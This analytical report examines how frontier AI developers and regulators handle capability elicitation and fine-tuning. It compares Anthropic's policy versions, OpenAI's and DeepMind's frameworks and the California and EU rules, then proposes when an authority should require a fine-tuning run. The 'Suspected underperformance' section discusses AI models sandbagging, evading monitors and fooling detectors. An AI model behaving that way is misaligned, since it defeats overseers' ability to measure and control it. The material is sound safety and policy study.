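Magic and xAI are the only companies that set capability thresholds without stating this intention. According to METR, they also rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most of the others. Weak elicitation alone could therefore keep a model's score below a threshold based on benchmarks.

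Even a company that intends to measure full capabilities may define its risk levels loosely. Microsoft puts a model at the lowest level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it doesn't respond to queries about attacks with them, or responds only with public information. Read literally, this includes a model that has extensive knowledge of such attacks but refuses to share it. Microsoft's evaluators may well remove the refusals first, but the definition doesn't require them to.

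A company that intends to bring out a model's full capabilities could do anything from improving the prompt to training the model for weeks. The details can vary widely even within one company's policy, as Anthropic has changed its standard for elicitation twice.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic was to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If the 1% refers to training compute, a model that took as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b would get about 21,000 H100-hours for elicitation, or roughly $95,000 at the price used earlier. That is less than the $160,000 in the cheaper of the two reinforcement-learning examples in the previous section.

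In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with more general requirements. Evaluators had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how later research would affect the results. Anthropic argued that specific methods can go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the buffer's exact size.

The numbers had not ensured good elicitation. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the evaluator keeps the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

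#### The 2025 minimum

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, has the most explicit wording on fine-tuning. It required Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Anthropic had to assume that attackers might bypass the model's safeguards or steal its weights, so it had to test versions without safety training. It also promised to consider how much an attacker might gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

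A developer can consider a possible gain from training without training the model to measure it. The only training Anthropic firmly promised was "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates", which amounts to general post-training and the removal of refusals. A helpful-only model that could use tools would meet this minimum even if it had never been trained on tasks like those in the test.

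Anthropic planned to cover later modifications by leaving headroom below the threshold. The headroom had to allow for customers who modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, and for thieves who modified a stolen copy. It covered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic conceded that the effects of such modifications were very difficult to estimate. In the results for open-weight agents, training raised scores by about 10 to 33 points, so headroom of 15 points would have covered the smallest gain but less than half of the largest.

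The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Weak elicitation could therefore count against the company on paper. In practice, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough.

Anthropic had to run a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It counted calendar months because it could not measure the improvements from these methods.

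#### A poor fit for autonomy

These rules applied to AI research as well as to weapons, but the standard of a realistic attacker suits weapons better. When Anthropic explained its May 2025 changes, it said that the threats behind its first AI research threshold involve AI systems carrying out sabotage by themselves inside the company, and generally don't depend on stolen weights. What an outside attacker could get a model to do is a poor guide to what it could do inside Anthropic, which can train it with far greater resources.

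Anthropic also set an easier checkpoint for AI research, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model fell short of this checkpoint, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds without further tests. This made the result on the shorter tasks decisive, and researchers have found large gains on software tasks from training open-weight models.

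In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. Fine-tuning might have made the judgement less subjective, but only if Anthropic used tests that the model had not already saturated.

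#### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The version that took effect on 8 July doesn't mention fine-tuning, and the word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog.

Anthropic's policy discusses modified models as a security problem. For the most serious weapons threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. At the threshold for automated research, it also recommends that they guard against employees who modify a model without permission. Good security makes it less likely that anyone will fine-tune the model for harm, but it doesn't show what the model could do after such fine-tuning.

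Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it has replaced detailed requirements with risk reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The reports include the results of capability evaluations and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. This change allows Anthropic to adopt better elicitation methods without rewriting the policy, and also to leave out fine-tuning without breaking a rule. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but the policy no longer contains an elicitation procedure to check.

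Elicitation still matters to the arguments the policy calls for. Anthropic expects early safety cases for AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work to rely heavily on the models' limited capabilities. Later ones could include tests showing that the models can't carry out irreversible sabotage. Such evidence is convincing only if evaluators have good reason to think that no ability remains hidden.

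The threshold for automated research has two parts, and a model reaches it by meeting either one:

- Anthropic's models would be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. For example, if computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

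Further training could greatly affect whether models can replace the research staff. It is unclear from the policy's wording whether Anthropic should count a model it could produce by training an existing one on its researchers' work. Acceleration is less sensitive to elicitation, because Anthropic can observe the pace of progress without test scores. But by the time acceleration is visible, the models have already been doing much of the work. The policy therefore also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and that forecast again depends on what the models could do.

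### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says, as quoted by METR, that its elicitation is designed to detect the levels of capability that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

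Fine-tuning a nearly finished model can show whether it needs safeguards before release, as in the gpt-oss study. But a developer that wants to know when a model reaches Critical has to test earlier checkpoints too, because testing only the finished model is too late to put safeguards in place during development.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The results were high enough for OpenAI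 to act without a fine-tuned score.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. According to the passages in METR, a model at these levels may pose a heightened risk if no mitigations are in place. Since trained refusals are a mitigation, this definition favours testing a model without them. It doesn't settle whether evaluators should also train the model on tasks like those in the test.

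### Laws in California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into law. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

This provision, which METR quotes, refers to thresholds the developer itself uses. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures and for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Developers can therefore choose different amounts of elicitation and describe their choices accurately in their frameworks.

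But developers have to comply with the legal frameworks they publish, so a company has a legal duty under this provision to fine-tune models before a tier decision only if its framework promises to do so. Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so adding or deleting a promise in that policy doesn't automatically change the company's legal duties.

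California's AI safety law covers more than weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan covers evaluations of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control of an AI system. Anthropic's evaluations under the law therefore already include autonomy.

#### The European code

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, commits to defining tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. Under a measure quoted by METR, the company must define these tiers by capabilities, though it may add other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

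Elicitation affects whether a company meets this last condition. Suppose the highest tier begins at a score of 50%, and a model scores 40% before task-specific fine-tuning and 55% after it. The model reaches the tier only with the fine-tuned score, in which case the company needs to define a higher one.

Tse and colleagues explain that European rules also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the model's provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The biology start-up METR imagined in its review of gpt-oss might fall under this rule if it retrained a model extensively and published the new weights. The start-up could then be responsible for evaluating its version, but only after the original developer had released the weights. The rule would do little to restrain a malicious group that ignored the law.

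### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator needs more than a published score to check whether a developer has done enough elicitation. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

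Anthropic promises to give reviewers the report with almost nothing removed and expects to spend some time answering their questions. It asks them to publish comments within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must understand how evaluations can mislead. They can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

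The policy does not promise reviewers access to the model. Without it, they could object that Anthropic had not trained the model on tasks like those in the test, but they couldn't train it themselves to find out whether that mattered. Even with access, 30 days would be short for an autonomy evaluation, since reinforcement learning on long tasks could take up most of that time.

Separately, Anthropic is giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. It is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. If METR's access extends to training, METR could do the kind of fine-tuning that it couldn't do with GPT-4. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, and METR has no general right to it at other companies.

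### Proposals for open-weight releases

The demand for fine-tuning is strongest for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can't fully assess these models' risks without testing modified versions. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, build on this argument to propose a framework for releasing open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the leading models. They call for adversarial fine-tuning before release and want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal states.

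The result would help to determine how the developer may release the model:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions | The developer publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | The developer releases the model in stages or to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable risk | The developer suspends or postpones the release |

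Under this scheme, a model that refuses every dangerous request could still fail to reach the green zone if fine-tuning made it too dangerous. Tse and colleagues also recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A dangerous ability is more likely to cause harm when a wider range of people can modify the model and nobody can monitor how they use it.

#### How strong an attacker to imitate

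The proposal describes four kinds of user. Ordinary users run the model as released, though they may use published methods to bypass its safeguards. Skilled developers can use low-rank adapters and similar tools on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have their own data, and their expertise and computing power are comparable to the original developer's.

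A professional team could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model. Ordinary users could then download it without knowing how to train a model, so the developer can't base the test on the average user's skill.

Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could get from the weights. This standard is more demanding than the one in the gpt-oss study, and it could cover the biology start-up that OpenAI's threat model left out. But a developer can't easily imitate a rival with equal resources, better data in one field and several years to work on the model. A fine-tuning test that fits into a release schedule would show only part of what such an actor could achieve.

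Besides fine-tuning, the proposed tests would cover merging an open model with another, removing some of its weights, adding backdoors and changing its internal activity as it runs. The proposal also calls for new tests of the affected parts whenever the training, tools or form of release changes materially. A company that had tested a model only for use through its own service would therefore have to reconsider the results before publishing the weights.

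#### What the proposal leaves open

The framework doesn't specify what budget, dataset or amount of training would count as enough, and there was no accepted standard for it to cite. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for testing modified models, although two recent toolkits were a first step toward one. Results can depend heavily on the training settings, and researchers measure the size of an attack differently, including by training steps, computing and human effort.

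A developer could therefore technically meet the proposal's requirement with a short fine-tuning run at poor settings. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers could game evaluations with superficial safeguards. They note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that withstands a short run may not be hard to modify.

The proposal is also less useful for autonomy than for misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but the thresholds they adopt from a companion framework do include it. A developer could therefore face a threshold for loss of control without a clear instruction to include that risk in the fine-tuning tests. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if evidence emerges that open release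 increases it, but such evidence may be slow to appear if developers don't test for it.

### The documents side by side

The standards and guidance discussed earlier fill some of the gaps in company policies, but they have no legal force of their own. The table sets them beside the company policies, the Californian law and the open-weight proposal for which the treatment of fine-tuning is clearest:

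| Document | Force | Fine-tuning in evaluations | Autonomy | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Voluntary, since replaced | Required for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals | Covered, through AI research | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Voluntary | Unmentioned | Covered, through AI research and sabotage | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports |
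| California's SB 53, provision on thresholds | Binding on large developers | Left to the developer's framework | Included in Anthropic's plan as loss of control | Developer |
| METR's 2024 protocol | Voluntary | Part of the work on development tasks | Its main subject | Evaluators, with a third-party check |
| McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard | Voluntary | Described in the report if done | Outside its scope | Developer |
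| International Network's guidance | Voluntary | Advice mainly on prompts and settings | Left to other documents | Evaluators |
| Tse and colleagues | Proposal | Necessary before open-weight release | Loss of control missing from the list of risks | Developer, with auditors who have full access |

Of these documents, only METR's protocol both covers long autonomous tasks and calls for fine-tuning models on such tasks. The 2025 Anthropic policy covered autonomy but required only more basic training, while the open-weight proposal requires adversarial fine-tuning mainly to guard against misuse.

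## Conditions under which an authority might require fine-tuning

METR's protocol is voluntary, so an authority that wanted fine-tuned scores for long autonomous tasks would have to require them. A fine-tuning run produces evidence for a tier decision, so the developer would pay for it needlessly if no plausible result would change the tier.

### The decision test

This rule follows from how METR's protocol uses a score, though the protocol doesn't contain it. Evaluators measure a model's horizon, adjust it for gains that nobody has yet elicited, and compare the adjusted figure with a threshold. According to METR, the right adjustment depends on what the developer wants to do next. It has to allow for fine-tuning that others might do later if the developer wants to publish the weights, and for the effect of the extra computing if the developer wants to train a larger model.

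Let *H* be the measured horizon, *g* the factor by which further elicitation might lengthen it, and *T* the threshold. The model belongs in the higher tier if

*g* · *H* ≥ *T*

Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 6 hours and the threshold is 16 hours. Fine-tuning would have to multiply the horizon by 16/6, or about 2.7, to change the model's tier. A run could not change the tier if fine-tuning could at most double the horizon, to 12 hours, but it is worth considering if a threefold gain, to 18 hours, is plausible.

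Under METR's formula, a model that solves every task at the lowest level and 95%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 15% and 5% at the six levels above it would have a total *L* of 4.25, which gives the horizon of 6 hours. A horizon of 16 hours needs a total of about 4.95, so training would have to add roughly 18 percentage points at each of the four highest levels. The open-weight agents described earlier gained about 10 to 33 points, but mostly on much shorter tasks, so an 18-point gain on work that takes days is possible but far from certain.

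The authority also has to weigh the chance that fine-tuning would change its decision against the cost of the run. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that training could take the model past 16 hours and, if so, a 50% chance that a run of the planned size would reveal this. The run would then have a 10% chance of changing the tier. If it costs $3.2 million, as in the more expensive case calculated earlier, it is worth requiring when wrongly leaving the model in the lower tier would cause more than $32 million of harm on average. The harm could easily exceed that if the threshold marks a risk of catastrophe, but is unlikely to if the upper tier only adds some paperwork.

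The threshold can also fall within the range of random error. If the 95% confidence interval around the 6 hours runs from 4 to 9, doubling it gives a range of 8 to 18 hours, which includes the threshold. METR offers two options in this case to a developer that has to be 95% confident of being below the threshold. The developer can run all the tasks again until the interval no longer includes the threshold, or treat the model as above it. Repeating the tests is usually much cheaper than training, so it makes sense to do that first.

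METR thinks most of the uncertainty is probably about whether the threshold is in the right place. If nobody knows whether the danger begins at 8 hours or at 32, a precise estimate of *g* is of little help, and the authority may learn more from studying the threat.

### Proportionality in European law

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Any demand from the regulator, including one for fine-tuning, must be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain what this means for model evaluations. Several of them work at the European AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity.

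A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, which requires it to be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no equally effective evaluation is less burdensome. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, too close to the maximum score, or suggest higher risk. Their example is testing whether a model can find unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. A test called HonestCyberEval gives the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench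 is closer to security experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and appears to need the most resources of the three.

Their examples of more demanding methods are longer runs and access to tools. They don't discuss fine-tuning, but it would be one of the most demanding steps in the same sequence. The sequence works only if evaluators fix spurious failures before they decide to stop at a low score.

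### Who could train the model

An authority has the strongest case for requiring fine-tuning when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must analyze the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Attackers may also be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

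Developers are unlikely to meet this standard without pressure. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four evaluation practices for open-weight models. They reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

A developer's claim that its model resists tampering can't replace a fine-tuning test, because an authority would need such a test to check the claim. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

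A better argument against testing open models that are far behind the frontier is that an attacker has little reason to improve a weak model when stronger ones are available. Tse and colleagues recommend only light evaluation for such releases. But the argument depends on what an attacker can actually get, because a stronger closed model may be less useful than a weaker open one if its provider monitors users and the model refuses harmful requests.

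Possible theft of the model is a less definite reason to require fine-tuning, because its weight depends on how likely the theft is. An authority could demand better security instead, which would also protect against other dangers. But better security would not address the risk from customers who can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's interface. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include both these models and open-weight models among those for which evaluators most need fine-tuning access. METR also includes the developer's employees among the people who might modify a model, and they may be the most important group for automated AI research.

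### Distance from the threshold and the cost of an error

Fine-tuning is more likely to move a model into a higher tier if its score is just below the threshold, since a smaller gain is enough. If the threshold is 16 hours, a model at 15 hours needs an improvement of only 7%. But a rule based on distance from the threshold gives developers an incentive to score just outside the range where fine-tuning is required. If the authority required it only for models above 8 hours, a developer whose model scored 8.5 would have a reason to put slightly less effort into the prompts. The authority therefore needs to check how well the developer elicited the model's capabilities before it measures the distance.

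When harm is irreversible, an error does more damage but is no more likely. Tse and colleagues note that after an open release, only measures in the wider ecosystem remain. European law gives some support for extra testing in such cases. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to the need to continue testing until evaluators have adequate confidence in the risk estimate. METR suggests that 95% confidence may be too low for capabilities with a high chance of catastrophe.

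The severity of a possible harm is a poor reason on its own to require fine-tuning. A model with a time horizon of 6 minutes would need a 160-fold gain to reach 16 hours, so the authority would learn almost nothing new by fine-tuning it, however harmful a 16-hour model might be.

### Suspected underperformance

This reasoning does not hold if the model may be hiding an ability. A model that does this can score any distance below its true level, so *g* has no natural upper limit and a very low score is no longer reassuring. The auditing experiments showed that training on the same kind of task can restore performance that prompting does not reveal.

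According to Redwood Research, a model's ability to underperform deliberately is limited because poor results on only a few tasks may stand out, while ordinary training is more likely to correct underperformance on many. A model that held back on research in general would be working against the many engineers trying to make it better at research. Broad underperformance on an autonomy suite therefore seems less likely than underperformance on a few sensitive tasks, such as evading a monitor, which commercial training may never cover.

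Suspicion that a model is underperforming is easy to raise and hard to disprove, so an authority that acted on suspicion alone could demand a fine-tuning run for every model. It would be reasonable for the authority to require some specific sign first, such as a break in the performance trend from smaller models. The lack of such signs is reassuring only for abilities that people can predict. Redwood Research points out that nobody knows how well a model should be able to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector, so a model could underperform at this without anyone noticing.

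Fine-tuning is a weak remedy if the developer has deliberately trained its model to fail the particular tasks in the suite. METR expects that elicitation won't fix this, because it improves performance on a general kind of task and doesn't target the test items. New tasks that the developer has never seen would be a better check.

### Whether the run would be informative

If a fine-tuning run lacks suitable training tasks and produces no gain, the authority learns very little from it. Such a run would probably also fail the European test of suitability. But if the lack of tasks were a complete defence, developers would have a reason not to build any. Mougan and colleagues propose that a regulator weighing the burden on a provider should consider how far the provider's constraints are self-inflicted. A developer that trains its commercial agents on thousands of tasks can hardly claim that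 it has nothing to train on.

The suite must also include tasks hard enough to measure an improvement over the model's current score. This is true for the 6-hour model, since METR's scale runs to 273 hours. If a model already scores near the top of the scale, the authority should ask for harder tasks before it asks for fine-tuning.

The decision test suggests a way to combine these conditions into a single rule, which none of the proposals does. To require fine-tuning, an authority always needs usable training tasks, a task suite that can still measure improvement, and a plausible chance of moving the model to another tier. Open weights, irreversible harm and signs of underperformance make the requirement more urgent, but a closed model that scores 15 hours could justify fine-tuning without any of them.

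### When the developer has already accepted the higher tier

Requiring fine-tuning is pointless if the developer already treats the model as above the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High capability in biology as a precaution. A score above the High threshold after fine-tuning would have led to the same safeguards.

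The gpt-oss run also left OpenAI's plans unchanged, but this one could have changed them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below o3 on average, and OpenAI published the weights. Nobody could have been sure of that result beforehand, and a much worse one would have been a reason not to publish. An authority has to decide whether to require a run before it sees the outcome, so it has to judge the run's value by the results it might produce.

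Precautionary placement covers only one threshold in one domain, so a developer that accepts High for biology may still need tests for Critical, or for automated research. It also works poorly for open weights. The safeguards of a higher tier usually include control over who can use the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Accepting the higher tier would therefore often mean not publishing them.

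When a model first reaches a level of concern on a weak test, METR would often prefer pausing to develop better evaluations over taking expensive measures against a risk that might not exist. It also warns that a developer under pressure could design the new evaluations to give the result it wants. If a developer accepts the higher tier for now and plans to use further tests to justify returning to a lower one, an outsider should approve those tests in advance.

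### What could take the place of a run

#### A fixed safety margin

The authority could multiply every measured horizon by a fixed factor. This costs almost nothing and causes no delay, but it requires a good estimate of the factor. The two gains that METR measured with GPT-4 give very different factors. If METR's own 8-point gain applied to each of the four highest levels in the example, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.6, from 6 hours to 9, which is still below the threshold. OpenAI's 26-point gain from general post-training would multiply it by about 4.2, to 25 hours, which is far above the threshold.

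The smaller figure is more relevant for a model that has already had good agent training, but it is also less certain.

Another approach is to forecast the margin. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel use compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement as an enhancement provides. If fine-tuning helped as much as using five times the training compute, its gain would be five. With enough measurements, an authority could estimate how this number changes over time and set the margin accordingly. Eli and Joel present their proposal as groundwork for experiments and say it contains a good deal of guesswork.

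A fixed margin doesn't measure how much a particular model would gain from fine-tuning. It disadvantages developers that have already elicited their models thoroughly, because the same margin applies to developers that have barely tried. It also doesn't protect against a model that is hiding more capability than the margin allows for.

#### Outside review of the method

Reviewers can examine how the developer elicited the model and recommend improvements, as METR did for gpt-oss. METR describes several degrees of outside control over elicitation. External evaluators could do all the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report for warning signs. The weakest option is a public statement from the developer that it has tried its best, with whistleblowers as the safeguard.

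A review can show that the work was careless, and it takes less compute than a new run. But if the developer didn't fine-tune the model, reviewers can only guess what fine-tuning would have added. In the 6-hour example, they might agree that the scaffold was excellent and still disagree about whether *g* is 2 or 3.

#### Fine-tuning by the developer under observation

The authority could let the developer carry out the run while observers watch. The weights stay where they are, and the people who know the training software best do the work. This is the only one of the three arrangements that measures a gain on the model in question.

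Observers can see what the developer tried much more easily than they can judge what a more determined team would have achieved. The second team that METR's guidelines recommend would address this problem directly, but it would be expensive.

A less demanding check would build on METR's advice to test an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model. The authority could prepare such a model, keep the password, and require the developer to apply the training procedure it used on the real model. If the developer recovered little of the hidden ability, the authority would have good reason to distrust a low score on the real model. A good recovery would be less conclusive, because the developer might try harder on the locked model.

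### Objections to a demand

#### Delay

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about one week. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could take the full 20 days by itself. The model may also change during that time, so the evaluators would be testing a different version from the one the developer releases.

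METR regards a month as a reasonable pause before a release or a larger training run. If a developer's team can't raise the score much in that time, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else could get a huge gain without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may later make such a gain easy. An authority could shorten the delay by having the developer build the tasks before the model is finished and train a near-final checkpoint.

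#### Small developers

A fine-tuning run that is a minor expense for a large company could take a substantial part of a small developer's budget. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should weigh a burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. But a model is no less dangerous because its developer is small, so an exemption for small companies could leave out a dangerous model.

Lowering the cost would be more consistent with the decision test. The developer could train on short tasks first and stop if the score doesn't change, unless someone suspects the model is underperforming on longer ones. A public institute could supply the tasks or pay for the computing. If a small developer's model is far behind the frontier, the test will seldom require a fine-tuning run.

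#### A dangerous model created by the test

A successful fine-tuning run may produce exactly what the threshold is meant to guard against. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluators' training data and methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers if leaked, but they think developers can probably manage such risks. Evaluators can work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, with temporary accounts, separated duties and a record of every action.

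METR wants thresholds for possessing a model's weights, among other actions, because someone might steal them. If training takes the 6-hour model to 18 hours, the developer possesses a higher-tier model from that moment. It therefore needs the higher tier's security before training starts, even though the model may turn out to belong in the lower tier. If the developer can't provide that security, the authority should use a safety margin instead of having the model trained.

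#### Scores raised by teaching

The developer may object that the fine-tuning run taught the model something it couldn't do before. Whether this matters depends on the tier decision. If the weights will be public, an attacker can teach the model the same thing, so the full gain counts as long as the attacker could afford the training and get the data. If customers can't fine-tune the model, the authority should count only the capabilities they might elicit by other means. To get some indication of how much the run taught the model, the authority can ask for scores after different amounts of training, and for the scores of a weaker model given the same training. When the evidence is mixed, the authority has to choose between accepting the higher score as a precaution and using the lower one, which may underestimate the model.

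### What a workable order would specify

There is still no accepted standard for worst-case fine-tuning, and the *Singapore Consensus* says it is unclear how to make such estimates rigorous, so the authority would have to specify the details in its order. The terms below illustrate such an order for the 6-hour model, assuming that its developer wants to publish the weights. They don't come from any published rule.

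| Item | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A professional team with full control of the weights and $2 million for computing |
| Starting model | A near-final checkpoint trained not to refuse, with the developer's best scaffold |
| Training data | The developer's own agent tasks, plus tasks of up to four hours supplied by the authority |
| Held-out tasks | New tasks of one hour to several days, which the developer doesn't see before the final test |
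| Access | Observers see the data, the settings and every development score, and can request one further run |
| Security | The higher tier's safeguards from the first training step, and no open internet connection |
| Time | 20 business days, after the tasks are ready |
| Disposal | Deletion of the trained weights once the reviewers have confirmed the result |

People will probably argue most about the adversary's budget, because it largely determines the result. Tse and colleagues want developers to imitate a well-resourced actor, which would require a larger budget. For automated research inside a company, a better standard would be what the developer would plausibly spend to make the model a good research agent for its own use.

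If outsiders do the fine-tuning, their access to the model determines which training methods they can use. Charnock and colleagues divide evaluator access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and read its output. At the middle level, they can fine-tune it on their own data, and at the highest, they can write their own training objective and inspect the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues think the highest level may be suitable when a deployment decision depends on the results, as it would for any run that passes the decision test.

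Disposing of the fine-tuned model includes deleting the intermediate checkpoints from training, since each may be nearly as capable as the final model. If the developer trained a low-rank adapter, deleting it removes the new abilities, but anyone with the original weights, the data and the settings could soon recreate it, so those materials need as much protection as the trained model. Some of them are still worth keeping so that a later reviewer can check the result. The authority could keep the transcripts and an encrypted copy of the data, and leave no one with a working copy of the model.

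The order should also state in advance how the result affects the tier. If the trained model's horizon reaches 16 hours, the model goes into the higher tier. If the whole confidence interval is below 16 hours and the development score has stopped rising, the developer can keep the lower tier until the model or the available methods change materially. If the score is still rising on the twentieth day, the authority could adapt METR's rule for uncertain results and let the developer choose between continuing the run and accepting the higher tier.
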